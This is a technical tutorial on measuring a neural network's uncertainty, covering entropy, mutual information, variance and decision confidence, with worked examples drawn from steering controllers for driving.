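Expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that mutual information must therefore be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. Any frame that triggers an alarm on mutual information would also trigger an alarm on predictive entropy with the same threshold. The advantage of the mutual information alarm is that it does not go off on frames that are merely ambiguous.

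For a single network ($T = 1$), the average is the sample itself, so predictive entropy equals expected entropy, and mutual information is zero on every input and therefore uninformative. This applies to most entropy scores for robot models, which come from one fixed set of weights. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) tests four such token scores and notes that they mainly reflect randomness in how the model picks its tokens. A high score could come from a choice between two good grasps or from an object the robot has never seen.

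Adding up the mutual information of several components of an action can also count the same disagreement twice. Suppose half the weight samples put all their probability on turning left and braking, and the other half put all theirs on turning right and accelerating. Steering and speed each have a mutual information of $\log 2$, which gives a sum of $2\log 2$. But the mutual information of the combined action is only $\log 2$, because the samples form just two equal groups.

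### Where mutual information comes from

Writing out both entropies shows what the subtraction measures. Since $\bar p_c$ is the average of the $p_{tc}$, predictive entropy equals $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_c p_{tc}\log\bar p_c$. Subtracting expected entropy leaves

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_c p_{tc}\log\frac{p_{tc}}{\bar p_c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t\,\|\,\bar p\bigr).$$

Mutual information is therefore the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the samples from their mean. It is zero only when every sample gives identical probabilities, however evenly those probabilities are spread across the actions.

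The formula entered machine learning as a way to choose training data. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to request labels for the inputs that would teach a model most. The natural score for an input $x$ is the expected drop in the entropy of the weights once someone supplies the correct answer $y$:

$$H(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H(w \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y)\bigr]$$

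For a steering network, this would mean computing the entropy of a distribution over 250,000 weights, and updating that distribution for every possible answer to every candidate frame. Houlsby's group noticed that the score is the mutual information between the weights and the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals the drop in the entropy of the answer once someone reveals the weights:

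$$H(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(y \mid x, w)\bigr]$$

Both terms now involve only the probabilities of the actions, so computing them doesn't require updating the posterior. The score is highest where the average prediction is uncertain but individual weight settings give confident predictions, so the group named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. They also explain that without the second term, selection relies on predictive entropy alone and keeps favoring points near decision boundaries and in noisy regions, where further labels teach the model little.

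*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) identifies expected entropy with aleatoric uncertainty, because fixing the weights leaves only the noise, and mutual information with epistemic uncertainty. The driving literature uses this interpretation, but researchers dispute whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty on every input.

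Their experiments include a small control problem called the wet-chicken, in which an agent moves around a square and returns to the bottom edge whenever it goes over the top. The network learned to predict the agent's next position from 7,500 random moves. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but the epistemic part was highest in the top right, where the sudden return makes the motion harder to learn. Predictive entropy did not reveal this. Selecting training data by the epistemic part over 150 rounds led to a test log-likelihood of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for selecting by predictive entropy (higher is better). In a simpler problem where the two measures rose and fell together, both selection methods performed about equally well.

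### Three actions and four weight samples

Take a controller with three actions, in the order left, straight, right, and four weight samples. All logarithms are natural.

On a clear straight road, all four samples give (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Predictive entropy and expected entropy are both 0.112, so mutual information is zero.

At a fork, all four give (0.48, 0.04, 0.48). The average is the same, and its entropy is

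$$-2\,(0.48 \ln 0.48) - 0.04\ln 0.04 = 0.705 + 0.129 = 0.833$$

after rounding. Each sample has this same entropy, so expected entropy is also 0.833 and mutual information is zero.

On an unfamiliar road, two samples give (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) and two give the mirror image, (0.02, 0.04, 0.94). Their average is again (0.48, 0.04, 0.48), so predictive entropy is again 0.833. But each sample alone has an entropy of only 0.265, which leaves a mutual information of 0.568. The divergence formula gives the same result. Every sample lies at the same distance from the mean:

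$$0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.48} + 0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.04} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.48} = 0.632 + 0 - 0.064 = 0.568$$

| Situation | Variation ratio, by votes | Variation ratio, by random draws | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0 | 0.02 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Fork | 0 | 0.52 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar road | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 0.568 |

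(The random-draw column shows the value that many draws approach. The votes at the fork assume that the software always breaks a tie the same way.)

At the fork, the samples all assign high probability to both left and right and low probability to straight ahead. Human drivers in the training data presumably went both ways, and more recordings of the same fork would not change the odds. The controller must choose a side, but nothing suggests that its interpretation of the scene is wrong. Smith and Gal describe the same pattern in handwritten digits, where an image halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high predictive entropy and low mutual information.

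The unfamiliar road produces the same averaged output as the fork, so software that uses only the average cannot distinguish the two. But on the unfamiliar road, half the networks consistent with the training data would steer firmly left and half firmly right, and at least half of them are probably wrong. The formula's original use gives the 0.568 a concrete meaning. If a human driver took over on this road and steered left, Bayes' rule would raise the combined probability of the two left-steering samples from 50% to 98%. At the fork, the driver's choice would give no evidence about which weights to prefer.

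The vote-based variation ratio happens to separate the two situations, but it is fragile when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose two samples at the fork gave (0.49, 0.04, 0.47) and the other two gave (0.47, 0.04, 0.49). Mutual information would be only about 0.0002, but the votes would split evenly, raising the variation ratio to 0.50. Such near-ties should be common with 200 narrow steering bins.

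### Softmax variance as a substitute

Some detectors avoid the logarithms and use softmax variance, which is the variance of an action's probability across the weight samples, averaged over all actions. Smith and Gal set out to explain why this rougher measure works about as well. Grouped by action, mutual information is

$$I = \sum_c\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}\log p_{tc} - \bar p_c\log\bar p_c\Bigr).$$

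The Taylor expansion of the logarithm begins $\log p \approx p - 1$. Substituting this turns every $p\log p$ into $p^2 - p$. The linear parts cancel, because the average of $p_{tc}$ over the samples is $\bar p_c$, and what remains is

$$I \approx \sum_c\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}^2 - \bar p_c^2\Bigr) = \sum_c \mathrm{Var}[p_c].$$

This is softmax variance multiplied by the number of actions. On the unfamiliar road, left and right each have a variance of $0.46^2 = 0.212$ and straight has none, so the approximation gives 0.423 instead of 0.568. The expansion is accurate only for probabilities near one, and when there are many bins, most have probabilities near zero. Softmax variance may therefore rank frames much as mutual information does, but it is not a usable estimate of mutual information.

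Total softmax variance is a convenient substitute for mutual information in optimisation. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to choose which hidden units to sample so that ordinary images would produce as little uncertainty and as few false alarms as possible. They minimised the total softmax variance because minimising mutual information directly was a difficult problem with many local solutions.

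### Which action the samples disagree about

On a two-lane road with oncoming traffic on the left, doubt between straight and left is much more dangerous than doubt between straight and right, but mutual information can be the same in both situations. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate uncertainty measures for each class, for decisions where some mistakes are worse than others. One of these measures is the variance of the class's probability.

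Plain variance has a drawback when the dangerous action is also a rare one. A probability with mean $\bar p_c$ cannot have a variance above $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$. For an action with a mean probability of 0.01, the ceiling is about 0.01, however strongly the samples disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by expanding the entropy itself around the mean prediction, where Smith and Gal expanded only the logarithm. The second derivative of $-p\log p$ is $-1/p$, so a spread in $p_c$ lowers the average entropy by roughly half the variance divided by the mean. This gives each action its own share of the total:

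$$I \approx \sum_c C_c, \qquad C_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}{2\,\bar p_c}$$

A variance of 0.0012 contributes 0.0012 nats for an action whose mean probability is 0.5, but 0.03 nats for one whose mean probability is 0.02. As an action becomes rarer, the maximum possible $C_c$ approaches one half, while the maximum possible variance falls to zero.

Toure and Stephens tested the breakdown on photographs of the retina, which a Bayesian network sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of them serious enough to need treatment. The test simulated a clinic that refers the most uncertain images to a doctor and leaves the rest to the network. The miss rate is the share of serious cases left to the network that it wrongly grades as harmless. Ranking images by the larger of the two serious grades' contributions gave an average miss rate of 0.285 over all referral levels, compared with 0.436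 for mutual information and 0.650 for the plain variance of the serious grades. At one realistic setting, with a fifth of the images referred, the gain was smaller, and the network missed 30.2% of the remaining serious cases instead of 33.9%.

The contributions of individual grades to the mutual information also differed clearly between two groups of errors with nearly the same average total, 0.024 and 0.027 nats. In one group, the network had classified severe disease as healthy, and in the other it had only underestimated the severity.

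The advantage depended on how the network drew its weight samples. With Monte Carlo dropout, the breakdown and mutual information scored almost the same, at 0.419 and 0.425, while a variant did much better, at 0.197. The variant's value is high only when the probabilities of a harmless grade and a serious one move in opposite directions across the samples. It also did best with an ensemble of five, but did clearly worse than the simpler score with the original network. A team building a driving monitor would have to compare both on its own weight samples.

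The total is the safer choice for spotting unfamiliar inputs in general. In one test, a network that predicted deaths in intensive care was given hospital records of newborns. The total of the two class contributions was higher for a newborn's record than for a familiar one 81.5% of the time. The contribution of the "death" class alone was higher only 74.0% of the time, because the unfamiliarity showed mainly in the other class.

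The approximation has weak spots too. Toure and Stephens add a check based on skewness, which compares the next term in the expansion with $C_c$:

$$\rho_c = \frac{|m_{3,c}|}{3\,\bar p_c\,\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}$$

Here $m_{3,c}$ is the average cubed deviation of $p_{tc}$ from its mean. They treat a contribution with $\rho_c$ above 0.3 as unreliable. On the unfamiliar road, the contributions sum to 0.441, which is 22% too low. (Toure and Stephens divide by $T-1$ when computing variance, which would give 0.588 with four samples.) The value of $\rho_c$ is zero here because the samples split symmetrically, so it doesn't reveal the error, which comes from later terms. With 100 classes, the sum instead exceeded mutual information by 17% for one network and 89% for another, so it may also be inaccurate with 200 steering bins.

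Mutual information is also the exact sum of one term per action, where action $c$ contributes $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}\log(p_{tc}/\bar p_c)$. On the unfamiliar road, left and right contribute 0.284 each. The exact terms shrink towards zero for rare actions, so $C_c$ is preferable when the rare action is the dangerous one. Computing both takes no extra passes through the network.

### Bins that have an order

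Entropy and mutual information do not depend on the order of the bins. If half the weight samples put all their probability on 3.00 degrees and the other half put all of theirs on 3.25 degrees, mutual information is $\log 2$. It is also $\log 2$ if the two halves choose hard left and hard right, even though the first disagreement would barely change the car's path and the second could cause a fatal crash.

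One remedy replaces the single choice among $C$ bins with $C-1$ yes-or-no questions of the form "is the correct bin above number $k$?". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) recommends this reduction for ordered classes, and the four measures apply to each question separately. With 200 steering bins, samples in neighbouring bins disagree on one of the 199 questions, and samples at opposite ends disagree on all of them. Mutual information summed over the questions is then 0.69 for neighbouring bins and 138 for opposite ends. A simpler option is the variance of the steering angle.

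### What a handful of samples can show

The formulas so far treat the weight samples as if they were the whole posterior, but an ensemble of five is a very small sample of it. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out how such a small sample affects the measures.

The estimate has a hard ceiling:

$$I \le \log\bigl(\min(C, T)\bigr)$$

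The mutual information $I$ is the information that an action carries about which sampled network produced it, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples or the number of possible actions, whichever is smaller. With four samples and three actions, the maximum is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. With five samples and 200 steering bins, it is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, even if every network picks a different direction.

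When every sample is certain, the readings also come in steps. Five certain networks and three actions allow only five values of mutual information, which depend on how the votes split:

| Split of the five networks | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 0 |
| 4–1–0 | 0.500 |
| 3–2–0 | 0.673 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.950 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.055 |

Small samples also underestimate mutual information on average. Expected entropy is a plain average, so its estimate is correct in the long run. Predictive entropy is not, because a few samples usually look more unanimous than the posterior they come from. If $\bar p_T$ is the average of $T$ independent samples and $\bar p_\infty$ is the average over the whole posterior, the expected shortfall is exactly

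$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T \,\|\, \bar p_\infty)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

The effect can be large when disagreement is rare. Suppose networks making up 98% of the posterior assign probability 1 to going straight, and the other 2% assign probability 1 to going left. The true mutual information is 0.098. About 90% of the time, five random samples will include no left-steering network, and the estimate will be zero. Most of the remaining sets will include exactly one, giving an estimate of 0.500. The average estimate is 0.049, half the true value. With 128 samples, the average rises to about 0.094.

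The jackknife, a correction from classical statistics, removes much of this bias. It recomputes predictive entropy with each sample left out in turn and uses the change to estimate how far the full set falls short. With $\bar p_{-i}$ for the average without sample $i$, the corrected value is

$$I_{\text{JK}} = T\,H(\bar p) - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i} H(\bar p_{-i}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t).$$

The jackknife correction needs no further passes through the network. If the posterior contains only the two kinds of network from the unfamiliar road, in equal numbers, the true value is 0.568. In one of every eight random sets of four, all the networks are of the same kind and the estimate is zero. Over all possible sets, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.440, which is 23% too low, and the corrected one averages 0.593, which is 4% too high. The correction can still make the estimate worse for a single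 frame. When the four samples split evenly between the two kinds, the uncorrected value is exactly right and the jackknife raises it to 0.718.

Christensen's group applied the correction to ensembles trained on small photographs and handwritten digits. The average mutual information stayed mostly level as the ensemble grew, as it should. When an ensemble had fewer members than classes, however, the corrected value still rose with each new member because the ceiling limited it. An ensemble of five with 200 steering bins has far fewer members than classes.

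The last limit concerns frames on which nearly all the samples are confident. If the expected entropy of $T$ samples is below $\log(2)/T$, some combinations of expected entropy and mutual information are impossible. This threshold is 0.139 nats for five samples and 0.005 for 128. Suppose four networks are certain of straight and the fifth gives left a probability of 10%. The average is 98% straight and 2% left, as in the posterior above, so predictive entropy is again 0.098. In the posterior, all of it was mutual information, but here mutual information is only 0.033 and expected entropy is 0.065. With this predictive entropy, 0.033 is the highest mutual information that five predictions over two actions can have.

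Christensen and colleagues proved the shape of this boundary for two actions. For more than two, it remains a conjecture supported by their simulations and trained networks. The boundary makes the ratio of epistemic to total uncertainty unreliable on confident frames, because a small ensemble forces the ratio down regardless of the posterior. It also explains part of the fall in mutual information as networks become larger and more confident.

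### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold that works for one controller can be useless for another with a different number of bins. Predictive entropy can reach $\ln 3 = 1.10$ with three actions and $\ln 200 = 5.30$ with 200, so 0.9 is close to the maximum for one controller and low for the other. If an engineer halves every bin and each sampled network splits its probability evenly between the two halves, predictive entropy and expected entropy both rise by 0.69, although the car steers as before. Mutual information stays the same in that case, but it can rise when finer bins separate predictions that used to share a bin. For example, if one sampled network puts all its probability on 3.05 degrees and another puts all of its probability on 3.20 degrees, their mutual information is zero with bins a quarter of a degree wide and 0.69 with bins half that width.

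The number of samples matters just as much. With 200 bins, a threshold of 2 nats could work for 128 dropout passes but would never trigger an alarm for an ensemble of five. Dividing each reading by its ceiling fixes only that part of the problem. In the posterior with 2% of left-steering networks, there are two actions and the ceiling is 0.69 for any number of samples above one, yet the average reading nearly doubles when the number of samples rises from five to 128. Readings from fewer samples also vary more. With a threshold of 0.2, five random passes per frame would set off the alarm on about 10% of such frames, and 128 passes on fewer than 2%, even though the average reading is lower with five.

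Even retraining the same network can make a threshold obsolete. Jain and Bates show that, for large datasets, mutual information is inversely proportional to the amount of training data, so a controller retrained on twice as many drives should give readings about half as high. Published thresholds may also be in different units. Sale and colleagues define their entropies in bits, while Christensen and colleagues use nats. For example, the unfamiliar road's 0.568 nats is 0.82 bits.

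## Computing variance and decision confidence for continuous actions

When PilotNet uses its original numerical output instead of bins, each of the 128 weight samples produces one steering command. This output has no probabilities to put into the entropy formulas for discrete actions. The usual measure of the commands' spread is variance, which grows with the distance between them. The examples below use steering angles in degrees.

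### Splitting the predictive variance

Suppose weight sample $t$ returns a mean steering angle $\mu_t$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$, which describes how widely human drivers' angles scatter around that mean. An angle drawn from this sample's distribution has an average square of $\mu_t^2 + \sigma_t^2$. The predictive distribution averages over all $T$ samples, so its mean is $\bar\mu$, the average of the $\mu_t$. Its variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

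$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\bigl(\mu_t^2 + \sigma_t^2\bigr) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between-sample variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2}_{\text{average noise variance}}$$

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Depeweg and colleagues use it alongside the entropy split and likewise interpret the first part as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric. The derivation uses only means and variances, so it holds for noise of any shape.

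Variances of angles are in squared degrees, and Depeweg's group suggests taking square roots where those units are awkward. The resulting standard deviations don't sum to the total standard deviation. For example, a between-sample standard deviation of 3 degrees and a noise standard deviation of 4 degrees give a total of 5 degrees, not 7.

Small ensembles underestimate the between-sample variance, as they do mutual information, but for the variance the correction is simple. With five independent samples, the formula above gives a value 20% too low on average. Dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$ removes this bias.

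### Where the noise variance comes from

A network can learn its own noise variance. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave a dropout network a second output for $\sigma^2$ and trained both outputs with the loss

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 .$$

The training images don't need noise labels. If human drivers' angles on a certain kind of bend have an average squared distance of 9 from the network's mean, the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2 = 9$, a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A larger $\sigma^2$ would shrink the first term but increase the logarithmic term by more. In practice, the network outputs $\log\sigma^2$, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

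This loss has a side effect that Gillis and Trappenberg describe as under-sampling the poorly fitted regions. The gradient that corrects the mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. If the network initially estimates the noise as 10 degrees on a difficult bend and 1 degree on a straight road, the same steering error produces a correction 100 times smaller on the bend. The network may then never learn the bend properly, and the remaining error counts as noise. Modified losses reduce the problem by giving more weight to examples with high predicted variance.

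The aleatoric and epistemic parts of the variance can also be hard to separate in practice. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) cites a benchmark in which several modern methods gave estimates of the two parts whose rank correlations often exceeded 0.94. Such estimates rank the inputs in nearly the same order, so the second adds little to the first. Kendall and Gal warn that the aleatoric estimate alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

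The older dropout formula has no noise output. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance of the dropout passes:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2, \qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a unit stays switched on, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The length scale $l$ reflects how quickly the engineer expects the output to change with the input. None of these depends on the current image, so $1/\tau$ adds the same amount to every image's variance without changing which images rank as most uncertain.

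The constant can still dominate the computed variance. In their 2018 driving study, Michelmore and colleagues used $\tau = 0.00328$, which adds about 305 to the variance for every image. If the output was in degrees, that corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 17.5 degrees. A steering angle picked uniformly at random from the simulator's range of −25 to +25 degrees would have a standard deviation of only 14.4 degrees. The team chose the length scale by searching for the highest accuracy, so the constant does not measure how much drivers vary. The constant also doubles if an engineer doubles the training data and leaves the other settings alone.

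A glare-washed road might have a between-sample variance of 1 and a noise variance of 25, while an unfamiliar dirt track might have 9 and 1. A network with a noise output gives totals of 26 and 10, so it ranks the ambiguous road above the unfamiliar one. The dropout formula with the 2018 constant gives 306 and 314, which is the right order for an alarm about unfamiliar roads, but the constant shrinks the difference to less than 3%. An engineer should leave out the constant and, where the network has a noise output, monitor the two variances separately. The 2018 study treated variance as the only measure available for a continuous output, compared with three for bins. A noise output adds a second measure for continuous outputs.

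### Steering at the obstacle

In their 2019 driving study, Michelmore and colleagues point out that when a controller is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the steering angle that minimises expected squared error is the average of the two, which steers the car straight at the obstacle.

Suppose four weight samples predict steering angles of −10, −10, +10 and +10 degrees, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 degree. The mean is 0 and every prediction is 10 degrees from it, so the between-sample variance is 100. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives a predictive variance of 101. The controller steers at the mean, but this angle is ten noise standard deviations from every prediction, so the predictive distribution assigns it almost no probability.

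If all four samples instead steer to 0 degrees with a noise standard deviation of 10 degrees, the predictive variance is 100, almost the same as before, but the between-sample variance is zero. This can easily happen. If half the drivers in the training data passed the obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each weight sample can express only one mean and one noise variance, training pushes every sample towards this answer. The car again heads for the obstacle, but an alarm based on disagreement between samples does not go off, so the noise variance is the only warning.

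*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates the two cases without splitting the variance. It is the total width of the smallest set of outputs that holds a given share of the probability. For a share of 68%, the set in the first case is two intervals of 2 degrees each, around −10 and +10, so the total width is 4 degrees. In the second case, the width is 20 degrees. The measure did well against variance and entropy in tests where a model could decline to answer its most uncertain cases. For a controller, though, a small width is reassuring only if the car steers towards one of the peaks. The width also does not show whether the peaks come from disagreement among the samples.

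### Decision confidence

Variance describes the spread of the weight samples but takes no account of the action that the controller chooses. Decision confidence, which Michelmore's team defined in the 2019 study, is the share of the weight distribution whose output lies within a set distance $\epsilon$ of that action:

$$\eta = P_w\bigl(|f^w(o) - \pi(o)| \le \epsilon\bigr) \approx \frac{\text{number of samples with } |\mu_t - \pi(o)| \le \epsilon}{T}$$

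Here $o$ is the camera image, $\pi(o)$ is the chosen action and $f^w(o)$ is the output of the network with weights $w$. A decision counts as confident if $\eta$ reaches a preset threshold. A reliable estimate requires far more than four samples.

In the obstacle example, the chosen action is 0 degrees and all four samples lie 10 degrees away, so decision confidence is 0% with a tolerance of 2 degrees. If the controller steered to −10 degrees instead, confidence would be 50%, although the between-sample variance would still be 100. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, all four samples would match the original action of 0 degrees, and confidence would be 100% even though that action steers the car into the obstacle. The tolerance therefore needs a physical basis, such as the largest steering error that keeps the car in its lane.

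Decision confidence can fall because the samples are widely spread or because the chosen action is far from where most of them cluster. If the controller steers to the mean, a low between-sample variance $V$ rules out both. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least a fraction $1 - V/\epsilon^2$ of the samples lie within $\epsilon$ of the mean. With a variance of 1 squared degree and a tolerance of 2 degrees, at least 75% of the samples are within tolerance, or about 95% if they follow a normal distribution.

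Decision confidence can be high even when variance is high. If 19 samples steer to 0 degrees and one steers to +20, the mean is 1 degree and the between-sample variance is 19, but decision confidence is 95%. Samples from a normal distribution with the same variance would give a decision confidence of only about 35%. Variance is therefore the better warning when rare, extreme disagreement matters, and decision confidence is better when a single badly trained ensemble member would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

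Decision confidence does not include the noise variance. If all four weight samples predict a mean steering angle of 0 degrees with noise of 10 degrees, decision confidence is 100%, even though the car is heading for the obstacle. An engineer could include the noise by drawing one random angle from each weight sample's distribution and measuring the share within the tolerance. With enough samples, that share would be about 16% here.

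The 2019 study defines the measure for continuous outputs but tests it on steering bins. It divides a steering scale from −1 to +1 into tenths, and the controller steers to the most probable bin. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the measure works for a controller that outputs the mean.

### Mutual information without bins

Entropy has a continuous version, called differential entropy, which replaces the sum over actions with an integral over the density $p(y)$:

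$$h = -\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy$$

The differential entropy of a normal distribution is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. A standard deviation of 1 degree gives 1.42 nats, but the same noise expressed in radians gives −2.63. Negative values are possible because entropy is the negative of the average log density, and densities can exceed 1. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes differential entropy as a relative measure for this reason. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, object that negative uncertainty has no natural meaning. They add that shifting the entropy by a constant would not fix this, because it has no lower bound.

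Mutual information is still the entropy of the predictive distribution minus the average entropy of the individual samples, and it is never negative. Changing the units shifts both entropies by the same amount, so mutual information is the same in degrees, radians or any other one-to-one rescaling of the action.

The difficulty is in computing it. The predictive distribution is a mixture of $T$ normal distributions, and Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, note that the entropy of such a mixture has no known formula. A common shortcut replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution of the same variance. If all samples have the same noise variance, this gives

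$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{predictive variance}}{\text{noise variance}} .$$

In the obstacle example, the result is $\tfrac12\log 101 = 2.31$ nats. This must be wrong, because four samples can give at most $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats, even for continuous outputs. The true value is very close to $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, because the two groups barely overlap and the steering angle shows only which group produced it.

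The shortcut overestimates here because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The error grows as the groups move apart. At −20 and +20 degrees, the shortcut gives 3.00, while the true value is still 0.69. The shortcut works well when the disagreement is about as large as the noise. For groups at −1 and +1 degree, it gives 0.35, and the true value is 0.34. It is exact if the sample means themselves follow a normal distribution and the noise is constant, which is what the last-layer Laplace approximation assumes.

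Some published formulas are even less accurate. For an ensemble, Bülte and colleagues replace the mixture with a normal distribution that has the average mean and the average noise variance, so they leave out the between-sample variance. Their formula gives 50 nats for the obstacle example. It is a valid measure of how far the samples lie from their average, but it is not the mutual information of the mixture.

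For a single steering angle, a computer can simply evaluate the integral numerically. Kolchinsky and Tracey offer a faster way, which compares the samples in pairs:

$$I \approx -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j e^{-D_{ij}}\Bigr)$$

If all samples have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, setting $D_{ij} = (\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/8\sigma^2$ gives a lower bound, and replacing the 8 with a 2 gives an upper bound. In the obstacle example, both bounds equal 0.69. For groups at −1 and +1 degree, they are much further apart, at 0.22 and 0.57.

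Mutual information also detects disagreement about the noise, which between-sample variance misses. Suppose all four samples steer to 0 degrees, but two have noise of 1 degree and two have noise of 10. The between-sample variance is zero, while mutual information is about 0.43. Bülte and colleagues consider missing such disagreement the main flaw of the variance measure, although they find variance easier to interpret overall.

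A similar problem arises with mixture density networks, in which each weight sample can output several peaks. Suppose two of four samples assign equal probability to −10 and +10 degrees. The other two assign 75% to 0 degrees and 12.5% each to −20 and +20. If every peak has a standard deviation of 1 degree, all four samples have a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. The variance split therefore shows no disagreement, even though the samples disagree about whether to swerve at all.

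| Frame | Between-sample variance | Noise variance | Decision confidence (2 degrees) | Mutual information | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road: all steer to 0, noise of 1 degree | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle: samples split between −10 and +10 | 100 | 1 | 0% | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Obstacle: all steer to 0, noise of 10 degrees | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Same mean and variance, different peaks | 0 | 101 | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

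(Decision confidence assumes that the controller steers to the mean and uses each sample's mean as its output.)

Guilhoto and colleagues derived a lower bound on mutual information for networks of this kind by subtracting an upper bound on each sample's entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the whole mixture. In their tests on three problems with several possible outcomes, choosing training data by this bound matched or beat every alternative, including variance. The bound is somewhat loose. It is 0.54 in the obstacle example and −0.15 on the clear road, so a negative value means only that no disagreement was detected.

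Other controllers generate random actions without providing a probability density. For these, Depeweg's group estimates each entropy from the distances between neighbouring actions in a large sample. This works well when an action has one or two values but becomes difficult when it has many.

### Several action values at once

An action can have several values, such as steering and acceleration for a car, or one value per joint for a seven-joint robot arm. The same split then applies to covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The total covariance is the covariance of the sample means plus the average noise covariance. An alarm needs a single number, commonly the trace or determinant of the matrix.

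The trace is the sum of the variances, so it depends heavily on units. Suppose one frame has a between-sample variance of 4 squared degrees for steering and 0.01 for acceleration, and another has 1 and 2. The first frame has the larger trace, 4.01 compared with 3. If steering is measured in radians instead, its variances shrink by a factor of about 3,300, and the second frame has by far the larger trace. Dividing each action value by the largest error the machine can tolerate in that value solves this, because a variance of 1 then always corresponds to a standard deviation equal to the largest tolerable error.

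The determinant measures the volume of the spread. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) takes its logarithm to turn each covariance matrix into one number. A change of units shifts every frame's value by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the determinant of the between-sample covariance is zero whenever the samples agree perfectly in some direction. Four samples that agree exactly about acceleration give a determinant of zero even if they disagree by 20 degrees about steering. An ensemble of five always gives zero for a seven-joint arm, because five points span at most four dimensions.

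Comparing total covariance with noise covariance avoids the zero. For several outputs, the Gaussian shortcut is half the logarithm of the ratio of their determinants, and it likewise tends to overestimate when the samples form separate groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) proposes another family of measures for several outputs. The engineer chooses a similarity function, which determines how strongly the measure reacts to extreme values.

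### Matching the measure to the output

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that variance and entropy measures follow from the same principle with different loss functions. Squared error gives between-sample variance, and logarithmic loss gives mutual information. On this view, choosing a measure means deciding how serious a wrong action is. For steering, an error of 20 degrees is much worse than one of 2 degrees, which favours variance or decision confidence over mutual information.

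For a network that outputs one steering angle and its noise, the most useful combination is decision confidence, computed with a physically justified tolerance, and a separate check on the noise variance. Together they detect both versions of the obstacle example. A network without a noise output can detect only the version in which the samples disagree. If drivers in its training data passed obstacles on both sides, its output should have bins or several peaks instead of a single angle.

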